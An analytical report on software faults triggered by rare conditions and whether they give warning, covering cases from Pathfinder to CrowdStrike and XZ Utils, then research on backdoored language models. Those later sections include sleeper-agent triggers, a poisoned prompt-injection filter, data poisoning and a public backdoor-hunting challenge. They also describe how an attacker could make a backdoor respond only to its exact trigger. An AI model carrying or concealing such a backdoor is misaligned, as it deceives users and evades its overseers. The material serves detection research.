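People may be slow to fix a fault even when everyone understands its precursor. When the US Social Security Administration pays someone too much, it can recover the money by deducting a little from each monthly benefit. Its software cannot process deductions after 2049, so the software deletes any part of the debt that would still be unpaid then. SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Overpayments with Recovery Agreements that Will Extend Beyond 2049* (2021) describes a person who owed $32,541 and agreed in 2013 to repay $25 a month. The system kept a record of $10,925, the amount due by the end of 2049, and erased the other $21,616.

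By the end of the 2019 financial year, the same limit affected 100,766 overpayments, and over $1.2 billion was missing from the system's records. The agency acknowledged the problem in 2011, 38 years before the limit, but had not fixed it by July 2021. It relied on staff to record the missing balances by hand, but an internal review in 2012 found that they had not done so in nearly 40 per cent of cases.

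### The 2038 limit in May 2006

Many computer systems store time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Those that use a signed 32-bit integer can count no higher than 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. The count will reach that limit at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038 and overflow one second later.

In May 2006, people who ran websites on a program called AOLserver found that their servers had started to hang. jmason.ie's *Year 2038 Bug Strikes Early* (2006) reproduces the mailing-list messages in which they worked out why. Their configuration files allowed a database connection to stay open or idle for one billion seconds. To find when a connection should expire, the server added this timeout to the current time. At 01:27:28 UTC on 13 May 2006, the sum became

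$$
1{,}147{,}483{,}648 + 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 2{,}147{,}483{,}648 = 2^{31}
$$

This is one more than the largest number allowed, and on at least one system the function that waits for the deadline then rejected it as invalid.

The odd timeout was a workaround for an older bug. Servers had been hanging when they closed connections to an Oracle database, so administrators chose a timeout long enough to keep the connections open. Another bug at the time prevented them from switching the timeout off by setting it to zero.

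One administrator, Jeff Rogers, spent a day tracing the fault and found that nothing on his system had changed. Another, Bas Scheffers, noticed that the first failures came exactly one billion seconds before the 2038 limit. Administrators could then get their servers working by choosing a shorter timeout, but this only postponed the overflow. With a one-hour timeout, the same sum will overflow one hour before the 2038 limit, unless someone also changes how the program stores or checks the time.

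This early failure gave anyone else with 32-bit clocks a billion seconds of warning, or almost 32 years. The AOLserver administrators had no warning, because their servers worked until the sum overflowed and then hung.

### Fleets that start at different times

When a fault depends on running time, the first failure in a group of identical machines can give warning of the others, as it would among Boeing 787 generator control units that started at different times. If a unit started *d* hours after the first one to fail, its owner has *d* hours from that failure to act, however long the fault takes to appear.

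Suppose ten units start at random times over 110 days, and nobody restarts them. On average, the second failure comes 10 days after the first, and the last comes 90 days after the first. If the units all start at the same time, the first failure gives no advance warning of the others.

The owners benefit only if somebody investigates the first failure and tells the others. A restart can hinder that investigation, because it resets the running time to zero and the unit works again. A technician who doesn't know about the fault may reasonably assume the unit is fixed. Regular restarts can also hide the fault across a whole fleet until somebody changes the routine. Patriot crews who moved every few hours, as the designers expected, would have stayed well below the 20-hour limit.

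The Patriots in the Gulf were such a fleet, and the Israeli data could have protected all of them because the error depended on running time and target speed, not on location. Officials gave the data less weight because they thought the Israeli unit had run its system for unusually long. But a running-time fault will usually appear first in a unit that runs unusually long, so this was a poor reason to think other crews were safe. People discount near misses in other fields for similar reasons.

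### The resets on Mars Pathfinder

NASA's Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997, seven months after launch. In mid-July its computer began to reset itself. The resets lost no collected data, but each one cancelled the rest of that day's planned work. Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, explained the cause that December in a message, *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997). The computer ran many tasks by priority, and a more urgent task could interrupt a less urgent one. A high-priority task that distributed data from the instruments had to finish within each eighth-of-a-second cycle.

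The fault occurred in four steps:

1. The low-priority weather task took a lock on a shared resource.
2. Medium-priority tasks interrupted it before it could release the lock.
3. The data distribution task needed the same lock, so it had to wait for the weather task, which in turn had to wait for the medium-priority tasks.
4. The scheduling task started the next cycle, found that data distribution had not finished, and reset the computer.

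Engineers call this priority inversion, because less urgent tasks hold up a more urgent one. On Pathfinder it occurred only when the weather instrument was collecting data and the medium-priority tasks were heavily loaded. According to *NASA tackles Pathfinder software glitch* (McHale, 1997), an engineer at the laboratory said the team had tested all the tasks at high rates before the mission, but not all at once. Data rates from the surface were higher than the team had planned for.

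Reeves's team had seen the same problem before the landing. This was early firing, and the reset did little harm because Pathfinder had not yet begun its work on the surface. The engineers tried to track the problem down but could not reproduce it. They gave it a lower priority because they were concentrating on the software for entry and landing, and they ran out of time. That software was still a worry on landing day. NASA (2013) recounts that minutes before Pathfinder entered the atmosphere, an unexpected message made the team wonder whether the computer had started an old version by mistake.

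Reeves defended the decision. The team had built the spacecraft to recover from resets and had tested that it could survive several during the descent, so a fault that caused an occasional reset was less dangerous than a mistake in the landing software. The lead time was at least about a week and may have been much longer, since Reeves doesn't say when the first sighting occurred.

After the resets on Mars, controllers planned to run activities one after another, according to the Associated Press's *Pathfinder Computer Takes A Little Break*. This kept the load down while engineers repeated the spacecraft's activities in the laboratory, where they reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours. Their software recorded the detailed order of events, which made the cause obvious. They changed a setting so that a task holding a lock would temporarily inherit the priority of any more urgent task waiting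 for it, tested the change, and sent it to Mars. The same recording tool had been available before the landing, but the team probably didn't yet know a set of activities that would trigger the fault.

The Pathfinder team had more success with another fault that it saw only once. Steve Stolper, a programmer, had added a check that a simple calculation gave an even number, as it always should. Cummings (2010) recalls in *Haven't found that software glitch, Toyota?* that the check failed once during testing and never again, despite many thousands of further attempts. The only credible explanation the engineers could think of was that the operating system had lost track of an arithmetic carry when something interrupted the calculation at exactly the wrong microsecond. They reviewed the operating system's code with the company that wrote it and found the bug.

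The engineers could work out why an even number had become odd by reasoning from a single failure, but they had to reproduce the missed deadline to find its cause. This is probably because very few things can make an even number odd, while almost any combination of tasks could have caused the missed deadline.

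## How were the software faults found that gave no warning?

The Pathfinder engineers could reason from a reset or a failed check. Other faults produced no smaller failure for users to notice. People found some of these when the full condition occurred somewhere safe, others by measuring something users never see, and the rest when they caused an accident.

### Eight months of continuous power

Boeing found the counter fault in the 787's generator control units during a laboratory test, after eight months of continuous power, according to Avionics Today (2015). When the counter overflows, the unit goes into a failsafe mode and the aircraft loses that generator's supply. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave the running time, 248 days, but not the size of the counter. The figure fits a signed 32-bit integer that counts hundredths of a second:

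$$
\frac{2^{31}}{100 \times 86{,}400} = 248.55 \text{ days}
$$

The AOLserver administrators ran into the same limit in 2006, with a clock that counted whole seconds from 1970.

The 787 has four main control units for its engine-mounted generators, so the loss of one leaves three. This redundancy protects the aircraft only if the units fail independently. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a flight, all four would fail together on one flight in a trillion. But units started at the same time also overflow at the same time, so losing all four is as likely as losing one. The Federal Register directive warns that this could happen in any phase of flight and that the crew could lose control of the aircraft.

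Airlines had flown the 787 since 2011 but would probably not have found the fault through their own experience. According to Boeing's maintenance records, they had already switched every aircraft in service off and on again during routine work, which reset the counters.

Boeing told airlines about the problem on 19 April 2015, and an FAA order that took effect on 1 May required them to switch off the electrical power at least every 120 days. The FAA estimated that each shutdown would take one hour's labour, or $85. An airline that missed one shutdown would still reset the counters in time at the next, after 240 days. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required a permanent repair, giving airlines a year from November 2018 to install corrected software.

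Engineers who suspect that a counter will cause a fault when it overflows can start it just below its limit instead of running an eight-month test. Linux sets one of its 32-bit counters to overflow five minutes after start-up, which exposes errors that would otherwise take weeks or months to appear. Testers of language models similarly put a future date in a prompt. Somebody has to think of the counter before using this shortcut, but a long run can expose a fault that nobody suspects.

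### Drives that stop at 32,768 hours

In November 2019 the server manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) warned customers about a fault in the built-in software of some of its solid-state drives. According to HPE (2019), an affected drive would fail after 32,768 hours of operation, or about three years and nine months. After that, nobody could recover the drive or its data.

The number is 2¹⁵, one more than the largest value a signed 16-bit integer can hold. The Register (2019) suggested that a counter was responsible and asked HPE about it, but HPE had not replied when the article appeared. An overflow is therefore a likely but unconfirmed explanation.

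Owners could use HPE's tools at any time to look up a drive's running hours, the quantity that triggered the fault. But they had no reason to think that 32,768 hours mattered until HPE told them.

Companies commonly protect data by spreading it over several drives, with enough duplication to survive the loss of one or two. As with the 787, though, the redundant units had the same fault and the same starting time. Drives installed on the same day reach 32,768 hours together, and HPE warned that they would probably fail almost simultaneously.

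HPE learned of the fault from the drives' manufacturer. Neither the bulletin nor HPE's later guide explains how the manufacturer discovered it, so drives may have failed first in other customers' machines. In the forum thread *HP Enterprise SSD Firmware Bug Causes them to Fail at 32,768 Hours*, one participant relays reports from at least two people who each lost six drives within 15 minutes. The reports are second-hand and undated, but they are a reason not to assume that the notice came before every failure.

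How much warning customers got depended on the age of their drives. HPE had corrected the software for eight drive products by 22 November. It scheduled corrections to another twelve for December, because none of those drives could reach the limit before then.

In February 2020 a supplier told HPE about a different fault that destroyed drives at 40,000 hours. This second notice gave most owners more time, because most of the affected HPE drives could not reach that age before October. Dell, which also sold the drives, said in an explanation quoted by The Stack that a check on the position in a list used N − 1 as the maximum instead of N. Since 40,000 is not a power of two, an engineer who tested the drives only at common counter limits would have missed the fault.

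Some owners never acted on this warning. On 8 July 2022, more than two years after the correction became available, the website Hacker News went offline when its main server's disk and its fallback server both failed. The hosting company estimated that the failed drives had run for between 39,984 and 40,032 hours. Someone investigating the outage had searched for problems with that model of drive and found nothing. A search for "40000 hours" returned plenty of results, but only someone who already suspected the running time would have tried it.

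### The first flight of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 39 seconds into the flight sequence of its first launch. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design, particularly its software, was almost the same as on the earlier Ariane 4 (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*).

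Part of that software aligns the system before launch, while the rocket stands still. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This allowed controllers to restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment, and they used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. The engineers kept it anyway, presumably to avoid changing software that worked.

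The failure then took four steps:

1. The alignment software calculated the horizontal bias, a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity.
2. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number rose above 32,767, the largest value a signed 16-bit integer can hold.
3. The program tried to convert the number to a 16-bit integer, detected an error and shut down its computer, as the specification required.
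4. The unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The rocket carried an identical back-up unit, which had failed for the same reason about a twentieth of a second earlier. The fault therefore occurred early in the back-up, but no person could have done anything in that time.

Engineers had considered this kind of error years before. They found seven variables that might cause it and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80 per cent, reasoning that these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane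 5's trajectory out of the system's requirements.

The project also missed a good chance to find the fault on the ground. Its engineers had planned to include the real inertial reference system in simulations of the whole flight. In 1992 they chose a software substitute instead, partly because they considered the real unit already fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the flight's trajectory data and reproduced the failure. A deliberate search could have found the fault before launch, but the board found no related event during the countdown or launch preparations that could have prompted one.

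### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, about 8.5 million Windows computers running CrowdStrike's security program Falcon crashed, according to Techzine's *One expected input field too many was reason for Crowdstrike BSOD*. Part of Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon new patterns of suspicious behaviour to look for, as data rather than program code.

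CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a mismatch in a new type of pattern that the company added to Falcon in February. Its definition had 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20. This did no harm as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything. On 19 July the company sent out two patterns, one of which had a specific criterion in that field. The program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed.

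None of CrowdStrike's checks created the condition that triggered the fault. The 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field, and the stress test used a pattern designed to match every possible value. The program that approved each new pattern was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 values, so it detected no problem.

CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Staged release could not expose the fault, because the new version was harmless until a pattern used the 21st field. The company did not release patterns in stages, and computers around the world had received the faulty one by the time it was withdrawn, 78 minutes after it was sent.

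CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for patterns too, so that if the first few computers crash, the company can stop the update before it reaches the others. But this fault could have been found without triggering it, by comparing the number of input fields defined (21) with the number supplied (20). On the day of the crash, CrowdStrike wrote a check that makes this comparison.

### Why the earlier successes were no evidence

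The Ariane engineers trusted the inertial reference system partly because it had worked on Ariane 4. CrowdStrike said it released the July patterns partly because earlier ones had worked. Under the clean-test formula, *n* successes multiply the odds that the software is faulty by (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the probability that a faulty version fails in each use. When *p* is one in 20, 50 successes cut the odds to about 8 per cent of their starting value. If a faulty version cannot fail in those uses, *p* is zero and the successes leave the odds unchanged.

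Neither fault could be triggered in earlier use, so *p* was zero. An Ariane 4 could not gain horizontal velocity fast enough in its first 40 seconds to exceed the limit. CrowdStrike's four earlier patterns of the new type all had a wildcard in the 21st field, which did not trigger the fault.

The records were good evidence that Ariane 4 would keep flying and that patterns with the wildcard would keep working. The mistake was to apply them to a faster rocket and a different kind of pattern. Lions and the board recommended that engineers identify every assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, and check each one against the limits of the equipment. They also wanted the project to presume software faulty until it was shown to be correct, which was the opposite of its habit.

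### Volkswagen's defeat device

In these cases nobody intended the condition to cause a failure, but Volkswagen's engineers chose their condition deliberately. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting diesel cars with a defeat device, software that detected the official emissions test. The test takes place in a laboratory, where the car drives on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The software detected it from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The emissions controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

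This reverses the usual arrangement, because the failure occurred whenever the car was not in a test. The fault occurred at full strength on ordinary journeys for years, but drivers could not measure the emissions, and inspectors measured them in tests, where the fault did not occur.

In a 2013 study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by putting portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and driving them on roads in California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in laboratory tests on rollers. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed near or below the limit on the road, which made it harder to blame the Volkswagens' results on the equipment or on road driving in general.

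The researchers were not looking for cheating, and their measurements did not reveal the software. Volkswagen at first offered other explanations and recalled cars for a supposed repair. It admitted to the defeat device more than a year after the study appeared, when regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

### The backdoor in XZ Utils

XZ Utils is free compression software included in many Linux systems. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years, gained control over releases and added a backdoor to the version published on 24 February 2024. The backdoor targeted sshd, the program that lets people log in to a Linux server remotely. That program does not use XZ directly, but several distributions (packaged versions of Linux) had modified it in a way that loaded XZ's library.

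The backdoor let its owner run any command on a server without logging in. The trigger was a message hidden in the data that a user sends to prove their identity. According to Securelist, the code first multiplies two numbers from the message, adds a third and continues only if the result is between 0 and 3. It then decrypts the message and checks for a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce.

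In a reply on a security mailing list, Patrakov (2024) reposted an early analysis of the backdoor by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda. Valsorda found that an infected server apparently behaved normally when it received a malformed or wrongly signed message, so inputs close to the trigger gave no sign of the fault. He concluded that nobody could write a reliable scanner to find infected servers over the internet unless the backdoor itself had a bug. Nobody would hit such a trigger by accident, so years of ordinary logins could have passed without a smaller failure to warn of the fault.

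Andres Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor on 28 March. According to his comment under *A backdoor in xz* (2024), he was running precise speed tests and wanted the computer otherwise idle when he saw sshd using a surprising amount of processor time on login attempts that failed immediately because the usernames were wrong. Much of that time was spent in XZ's library, in code that his tool could not identify. His comment corrected the common account that he had noticed his logins becoming slow. His report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), gives the time for a failed login as 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it.

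The slow step was part of the backdoor's set-up. Before the backdoor could intercept anything, it had to search tables in memory for the functions it would replace, and it did this whether or not the attacker ever sent a message. The delay Freund found was therefore a side effect of how the attacker had installed the backdoor, rather than a smaller version of the failure itself. A faster installation could have had exactly the same trigger with no noticeable delay.

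The attacker had also made the delay harder to investigate. The code checked for several debugging tools, and it skipped its set-up if it found a setting that is normally present in a terminal window. An engineer who started sshd by hand to study the delay might therefore no longer see it.

An earlier trace had appeared on 4 March, when users of Red Hat's Linux distributions began seeing errors from Valgrind, a tool that detects improper use of memory. Jones (2024), a Red Hat engineer, later explained that a bug in the backdoor caused them. Red Hat's developers reported the errors to the maintainer, Jia Tan, as they normally would. On 8 March Jia Tan published a fake repair as a distraction, and the next day changed the hidden files to remove the real cause of the errors. As in the "I hate you" experiment, this second change removed the symptom but left the backdoor in place.

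While they waited for a new release, the developers of Fedora 40, one of those distributions, turned off the feature that the errors pointed to. The backdoor depended on that feature, so they disabled the backdoor without knowing it existed. Freund had also seen an odd Valgrind message in automated tests a few weeks before his discovery, but he remembered it only after the processor time had made him suspicious. He said finding the backdoor had "required a lot of coincidences". Debian, another Linux distribution, had adopted the repaired version the day before.

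### The cases side by side

| Case | Condition | Precursor | How people found the fault | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | About 20 hours of running, then an incoming Scud | Range gate shifted by 20 per cent after 8 hours | Israeli data recorders | 14 days before the attack |
| Card terminals | Dates in 2000 | Refusal of cards that expired in 2000 | Failed payments in shops | Almost two years in one grocery |
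| US Social Security debts | Repayments after 2049 | Missing balances on long repayment plans | The agency acknowledged it in 2011 | 38 years |
| AOLserver, 2006 | Clock plus timeout reaches 2³¹ seconds | None for these servers | Servers hung | None for these servers; almost 32 years for other 32-bit clocks |
| Mars Pathfinder, 1997 | Weather readings during heavy load | A reset before landing | Engineers reproduced the resets on Earth | At least about a week |
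| Boeing 787, 2015 | 248 days of continuous power | None before the counter overflowed | Long laboratory test | No known failure in flight |
| HPE drives, 2019 | 32,768 hours of operation | None known in a single drive | Manufacturer's notice | Depended on the drive's age |
| Ariane 501, 1996 | Horizontal bias above 32,767 | Back-up unit failed first | The accident | About a twentieth of a second |
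| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Specific criterion in the 21st field | None | The mass crash | None |
| Volkswagen | Driving unlike the official test | None; full failure on the road from the start | Emissions measured on the road | None |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Message signed with the attacker's key | Memory errors and extra processor time | A developer investigated the processor time | 24 days from the first errors to discovery; no known attack |

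Nobody can calculate from this table how often condition-triggered faults give warning. The faults in it are well known because they caused a disaster, nearly caused one or involved a deception, and there is no count of the wider set of dormant faults to which they belonged.

Suppose 1,000 products each contain one such fault. In 900 of them, an early sign leads an engineer to repair it, and nobody writes about it. The other 100 fail without warning, and ten of those failures make the news. A table compiled from the news would contain no precursors, although 90 per cent of the faults had one. Selection can also make precursors look more common than they are, because an ignored warning makes a failure more scandalous and so more likely to attract an inquiry.

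The depth of investigation also varies. Official investigators reconstructed the Patriot and Ariane failures in detail, including the events that led up to them. The public knows almost nothing about what the drive manufacturer saw before November 2019, so "none known" in the drive row is much weaker evidence of no warning than "none" in the CrowdStrike row.

To estimate how often faults give warning, researchers would need every fault found in a set of products and a record of whether a smaller sign came before each full failure. The IBM figures that Adams published in 1984 cover whole products and show how often faults caused problems, but they don't show what happened beforehand. Researchers who plant backdoors in language models know how many faults they started with, but they chose what those faults would be.

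## Do backdoored language models react to inputs close to the trigger?

Many backdoored language models, which learn their triggers from examples, respond to inputs close to the trigger. How close an input must be, and in what respect, varies greatly between models. By contrast, inputs close to the XZ backdoor's trigger had no visible effect.

### Fragments of a known trigger

Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger, so they can test parts of it. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues did this with the "I hate you" backdoor, whose trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, is five tokens long. For each length from zero to five tokens, they drew 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens, without repeating a token within a selection. They combined these selections with prompts the models had not seen in training and measured how often the backdoor activated.

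The researchers tested three families of models. The smallest model, a version of Gemma 3, responded to a single token about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B, the largest, also responded often, especially to fragments of three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini, which is between them in size, responded least. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, though three families are too few to rule one out.

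The 50 per cent average probably hides large differences between tokens. In the Gemma model, the vertical bar alone was enough to trigger the backdoor. If two of the five tokens are bars, a random one-token draw is a bar 40 per cent of the time, so most of the average could come from a single character that nearly always works. A five-token trigger has only five single tokens to draw, so 100 draws test each about 20 times. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about those tokens than about fragments in general.

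Other models responded to phrases with a similar meaning to the trigger. Whether similar spelling or similar meaning sets off the backdoor therefore depends on the model, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger can't tell in advance which applies. These reactions to inexact triggers still help investigators, because a scanner that recovers only part of a trigger can often set off the backdoor and expose the model.

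It could also help ordinary users notice the backdoor. People type vertical bars to separate the columns of a table or to link commands in a terminal. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test such text, but if the bar also triggers the backdoor there, someone would probably see "I hate you" within days of the Gemma model's release.

### Which resemblance counts

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) examined more closely what a model treats as similar. An adapter is a small file of weight changes that people download and add to an existing model. Lelle's adapters turned Qwen 2.5, a model with 1.5 billion weights, into a filter for prompt injections, which are messages that try to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. The trigger was a reference to a section of RFC 8472, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. The poisoned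 filter was about 95 per cent accurate on ordinary messages, but it labelled an attack harmless when the attack began with this reference.

Lelle then tried 42 opening phrases in ten categories. References to any RFC worked 96 per cent of the time on average, although the filter had been trained on only one. References to other technical catalogues with the same layout and section numbers worked 17 per cent of the time. The model had learned to respond to the letters "RFC" and mostly ignored the form of the citation. A tester who tried a few official-looking citations could easily have missed the fault.

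Llama 3.2, with 1 billion weights, was trained on the same data but responded instead to the ordinary word "per", which began the trigger. Phrases that opened with "per" in lower case activated the backdoor 90 per cent of the time, even when the rest was unrelated rare words, while other phrases did so 5 per cent of the time. When Qwen was trained on a second trigger, a longer phrase about an administrator's override, variants with a different verb or ending also activated the backdoor. Variants with different letter case did not, and neither did any phrase from the other categories.

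Lelle also used responses to a set of opening phrases to identify which of 34 adapters were poisoned. The method separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly when the set included a phrase close to the trigger, and without one it still caught 83 to 87 per cent of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. However, one of its two measures failed completely on the override trigger because none of the phrases was close to it.

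The filter's users would have had much less chance of noticing. When a network engineer mentions an RFC in a harmless message, the filter correctly labels it "benign". The fault shows only if someone else's attack happens to begin with an RFC reference, and even then it could look like an ordinary error, since the filter missed about 8 per cent of attacks anyway. Near-trigger events could therefore be fairly common here while people recognise almost none of them.

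### Models that wrote their own triggers

People who don't know the trigger can also use the model's outputs to get closer to it. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) fine-tuned six open models, with 3 to 15 billion weights each, to print an attack label in response to certain requests, including one to show login credentials. They then gave each model 20 everyday prompts, such as a greeting, a sum and a question about making coffee.

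The researchers first sent every prompt ten times to every model. Only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model set off a backdoor. A plea for help with lost credentials, which is close in meaning to the planted requests, set off the Mistral model's backdoor all ten times but none of the other five models' backdoors.

In the second test, the researchers fed each answer back to the model as its next input, for up to ten steps. This set off a backdoor in 23 of the 120 chains and in five of the six models. The backdoor in the sixth, the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, never activated. The original models, without the backdoors, produced two false alarms in 120 chains. Both came from Llama-3.2, which mentioned surveillance in a harmless context and matched a keyword in the researchers' check. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms and still exposed the same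 five models, though in only 13 chains.

Some chains contained a sign shortly before the backdoor fired. In one, Mistral began with a question about the programming language Python and asked for database credentials with full access at the eighth step, and the attack label appeared at the ninth. In another, a conversation about coffee turned into a request for the key to a payment account. The backdoored Granite model drifted from offering help to asking the user to share data, one step before its backdoor fired. The clean Granite model stayed on topic for all ten steps and never asked for data. Backdoored models also tended to give shorter, more casual replies than clean ones.

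Hasan and Hossain trace these signs to the training data, although they resemble a growing fault. The loop, an unusual procedure, puts the model's answer where a user's message should be, which prompts the model to write the sort of message users sent in training. In this experiment, 80 per cent of those messages were triggers. The request for credentials was therefore the trigger itself, which the model wrote and then answered one step later, so the lead time was a single step.

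That 80 per cent share is also the main reason to be cautious about the result. Hasan and Hossain put the share in realistic attacks at 1 to 3 per cent and did not test the method at those levels. A model that had seen far fewer triggers would probably be much less likely to write one.

### Boundaries that training made sharper

Backdoored models react to inputs close to the trigger partly because of careless training. If the training data pair the trigger with the harmful response but include no contrasting examples (similar inputs with normal responses), nothing in the data teaches the model to distinguish the trigger from inputs that resemble it. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), a filter corrupted to reject queries about ChatGPT also rejected between 47.5 and 70 per cent of similar queries about Claude, but only 18.8 per cent when the training included contrasting examples. Adversarial training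 had a similar effect on the original "I hate you" model.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured near-trigger accuracy in two of their experiments. This is the share of prompts with a similar-looking but distinct trigger on which the model behaves normally. In one, they trained a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German, and in the other they trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that it would usually refuse. Near-trigger accuracy stayed high in both experiments. In the second, it stayed high whether the training data contained a thousand harmless examples or a hundred thousand.

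The paper is better known for another result, that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. That experiment did not test inputs close to the trigger. According to Anthropic's summary, the researchers took 300 passages of clean text and compared the models' output with and without the exact trigger.

Differences in testing and training may explain why Bullwinkel and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Souly and colleagues. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a Llama-3.1-8B model often responded to three tokens of its trigger. Both teams used the same base model, so its size and design cannot account for the difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments, which consist entirely of the trigger's own tokens, while Souly and colleagues tested lookalikes, which may share few of them. A model that responds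 to one distinctive token would react to a fragment containing it but might not react to a lookalike. Souly and colleagues' training data also included harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals, which would have taught the model that the request alone was not enough.

An attacker who wants a backdoor to stay hidden has good reason to make it react only to the exact trigger, and can test the model on similar inputs before releasing it. Researchers who plant backdoors to study something else have less reason to do this. The backdoors in published experiments that also react to similar inputs may therefore overstate how much warning a carefully made one would give. This concern doesn't apply to accidental faults, because nobody has tried to hide them.

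### A public search for unknown triggers

Jane Street, a trading firm, tested what outsiders could find without being told the trigger. In February 2026 it invited the public to examine three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, and a warm-up model with about 7 billion. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an account by two entrants, participants could download all the weights and use an online service to send prompts to the large models and record their activations.

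Jane Street later published some of the answers, which *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* relays. The warm-up model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made it recite the golden ratio in English words. The first large model responded to a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes by fixed rules. When the board was written with the letter O and full stops, the model worked out the next state. Jane Street has not disclosed the other two triggers, because nobody fully identified them. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports that about 15 of roughly 100 entrants solved the warm-up and three solved the first large model.

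The model that most people solved, the warm-up, was also the one with a loose trigger. According to Jane Street, this backdoor had come out looser than planned, and simply bringing up pi was often enough to set it off. But the warm-up was also far easier to study because it was small enough to run on an entrant's own hardware, so the loose trigger may explain only part of why more people solved it.

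One entrant's tests suggest that the trigger was misplaced as well as broad. In *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, a discussion opened by Jane Street's ricsonc, the entrant reports trying six versions of the digits, from 11 to 16 of them, under two system prompts. The golden ratio appeared in eight of about 1,200 samples. About 200 of those samples used exactly 15 digits, so even if all eight successes came from them, the official trigger worked at most 4 per cent of the time. Casual mentions of pi worked more readily. This is one person's unconfirmed report, but if it is right, the model failed most readily on the "near misses", and the intended trigger lay close to the edge of the failure region.

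One backdoored model reacted to a range of related prompts, which made the backdoor easier to find but its exact trigger harder to identify. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how another entrant exaggerated the changes that fine-tuning had made to the warm-up model's weights until it recited the golden ratio unprompted. This suggested that the trigger was mathematical. The entrant then asked the warm-up model, without the exaggerated changes, for the first hundred million digits of pi, and it also recited the golden ratio. Some requests about other constants had the same effect. So many prompts worked that the entrant doubted they had found the trigger.

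The first large model's trigger was much stricter. The model advanced a bare grid of Os and full stops, but replied normally when the same entrant put "Solve this" above the grid or used Xs. The entrant had found the pattern by examining the weights, where tokens containing the letter O stood out. Kruger reports that Jane Street listed this kind of analysis among the winning approaches. The two entrants who began by sending the large models a wide range of automated prompts said this had not quite worked.

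### Near misses that were nothing of the kind

The challenge also produced a lot of suspicious behavior unrelated to the planted backdoors. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes asking the first large model to write a login function. With no system prompt, the model's code compared scrambled versions of the passwords, which is the safer method. When the system prompt gave the current year as 2025, the code compared them as plain text. The model returned to the safer method when the year was 2026 or when the entrant removed a colon. The word "Hello" also produced the unsafe code, though "bananas" did not. The official trigger was a grid of cells, although the response to the year would have made anyone who knew the sleeper-agent research suspicious.

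Kruger announced solutions to all three large models in March 2026, after logging more than 5,000 tests. He believed the first became compliant when the system prompt gave the date as October 2025. He had tried other months of 2025 and October of other years, and none had the same effect. In May he compared his answers with Jane Street's and withdrew them all. He concluded that the models had been role-playing as his prompts suggested, which the unmodified model might also have done. His analysis of the weights had in fact turned up the letter O and the full stop, but he had dismissed them as noise.

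Both entrants had repeatable results and ran controls, but they lacked a good estimate of how often a clean model changes its behaviour after an equally trivial change to the prompt. Boettiger and Hastings made the same point about ecological warning signals. The entrants knew that each model had a backdoor. A user who doesn't know that has even less reason to connect an odd answer with a hidden fault.

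### How often would ordinary users meet a near miss?

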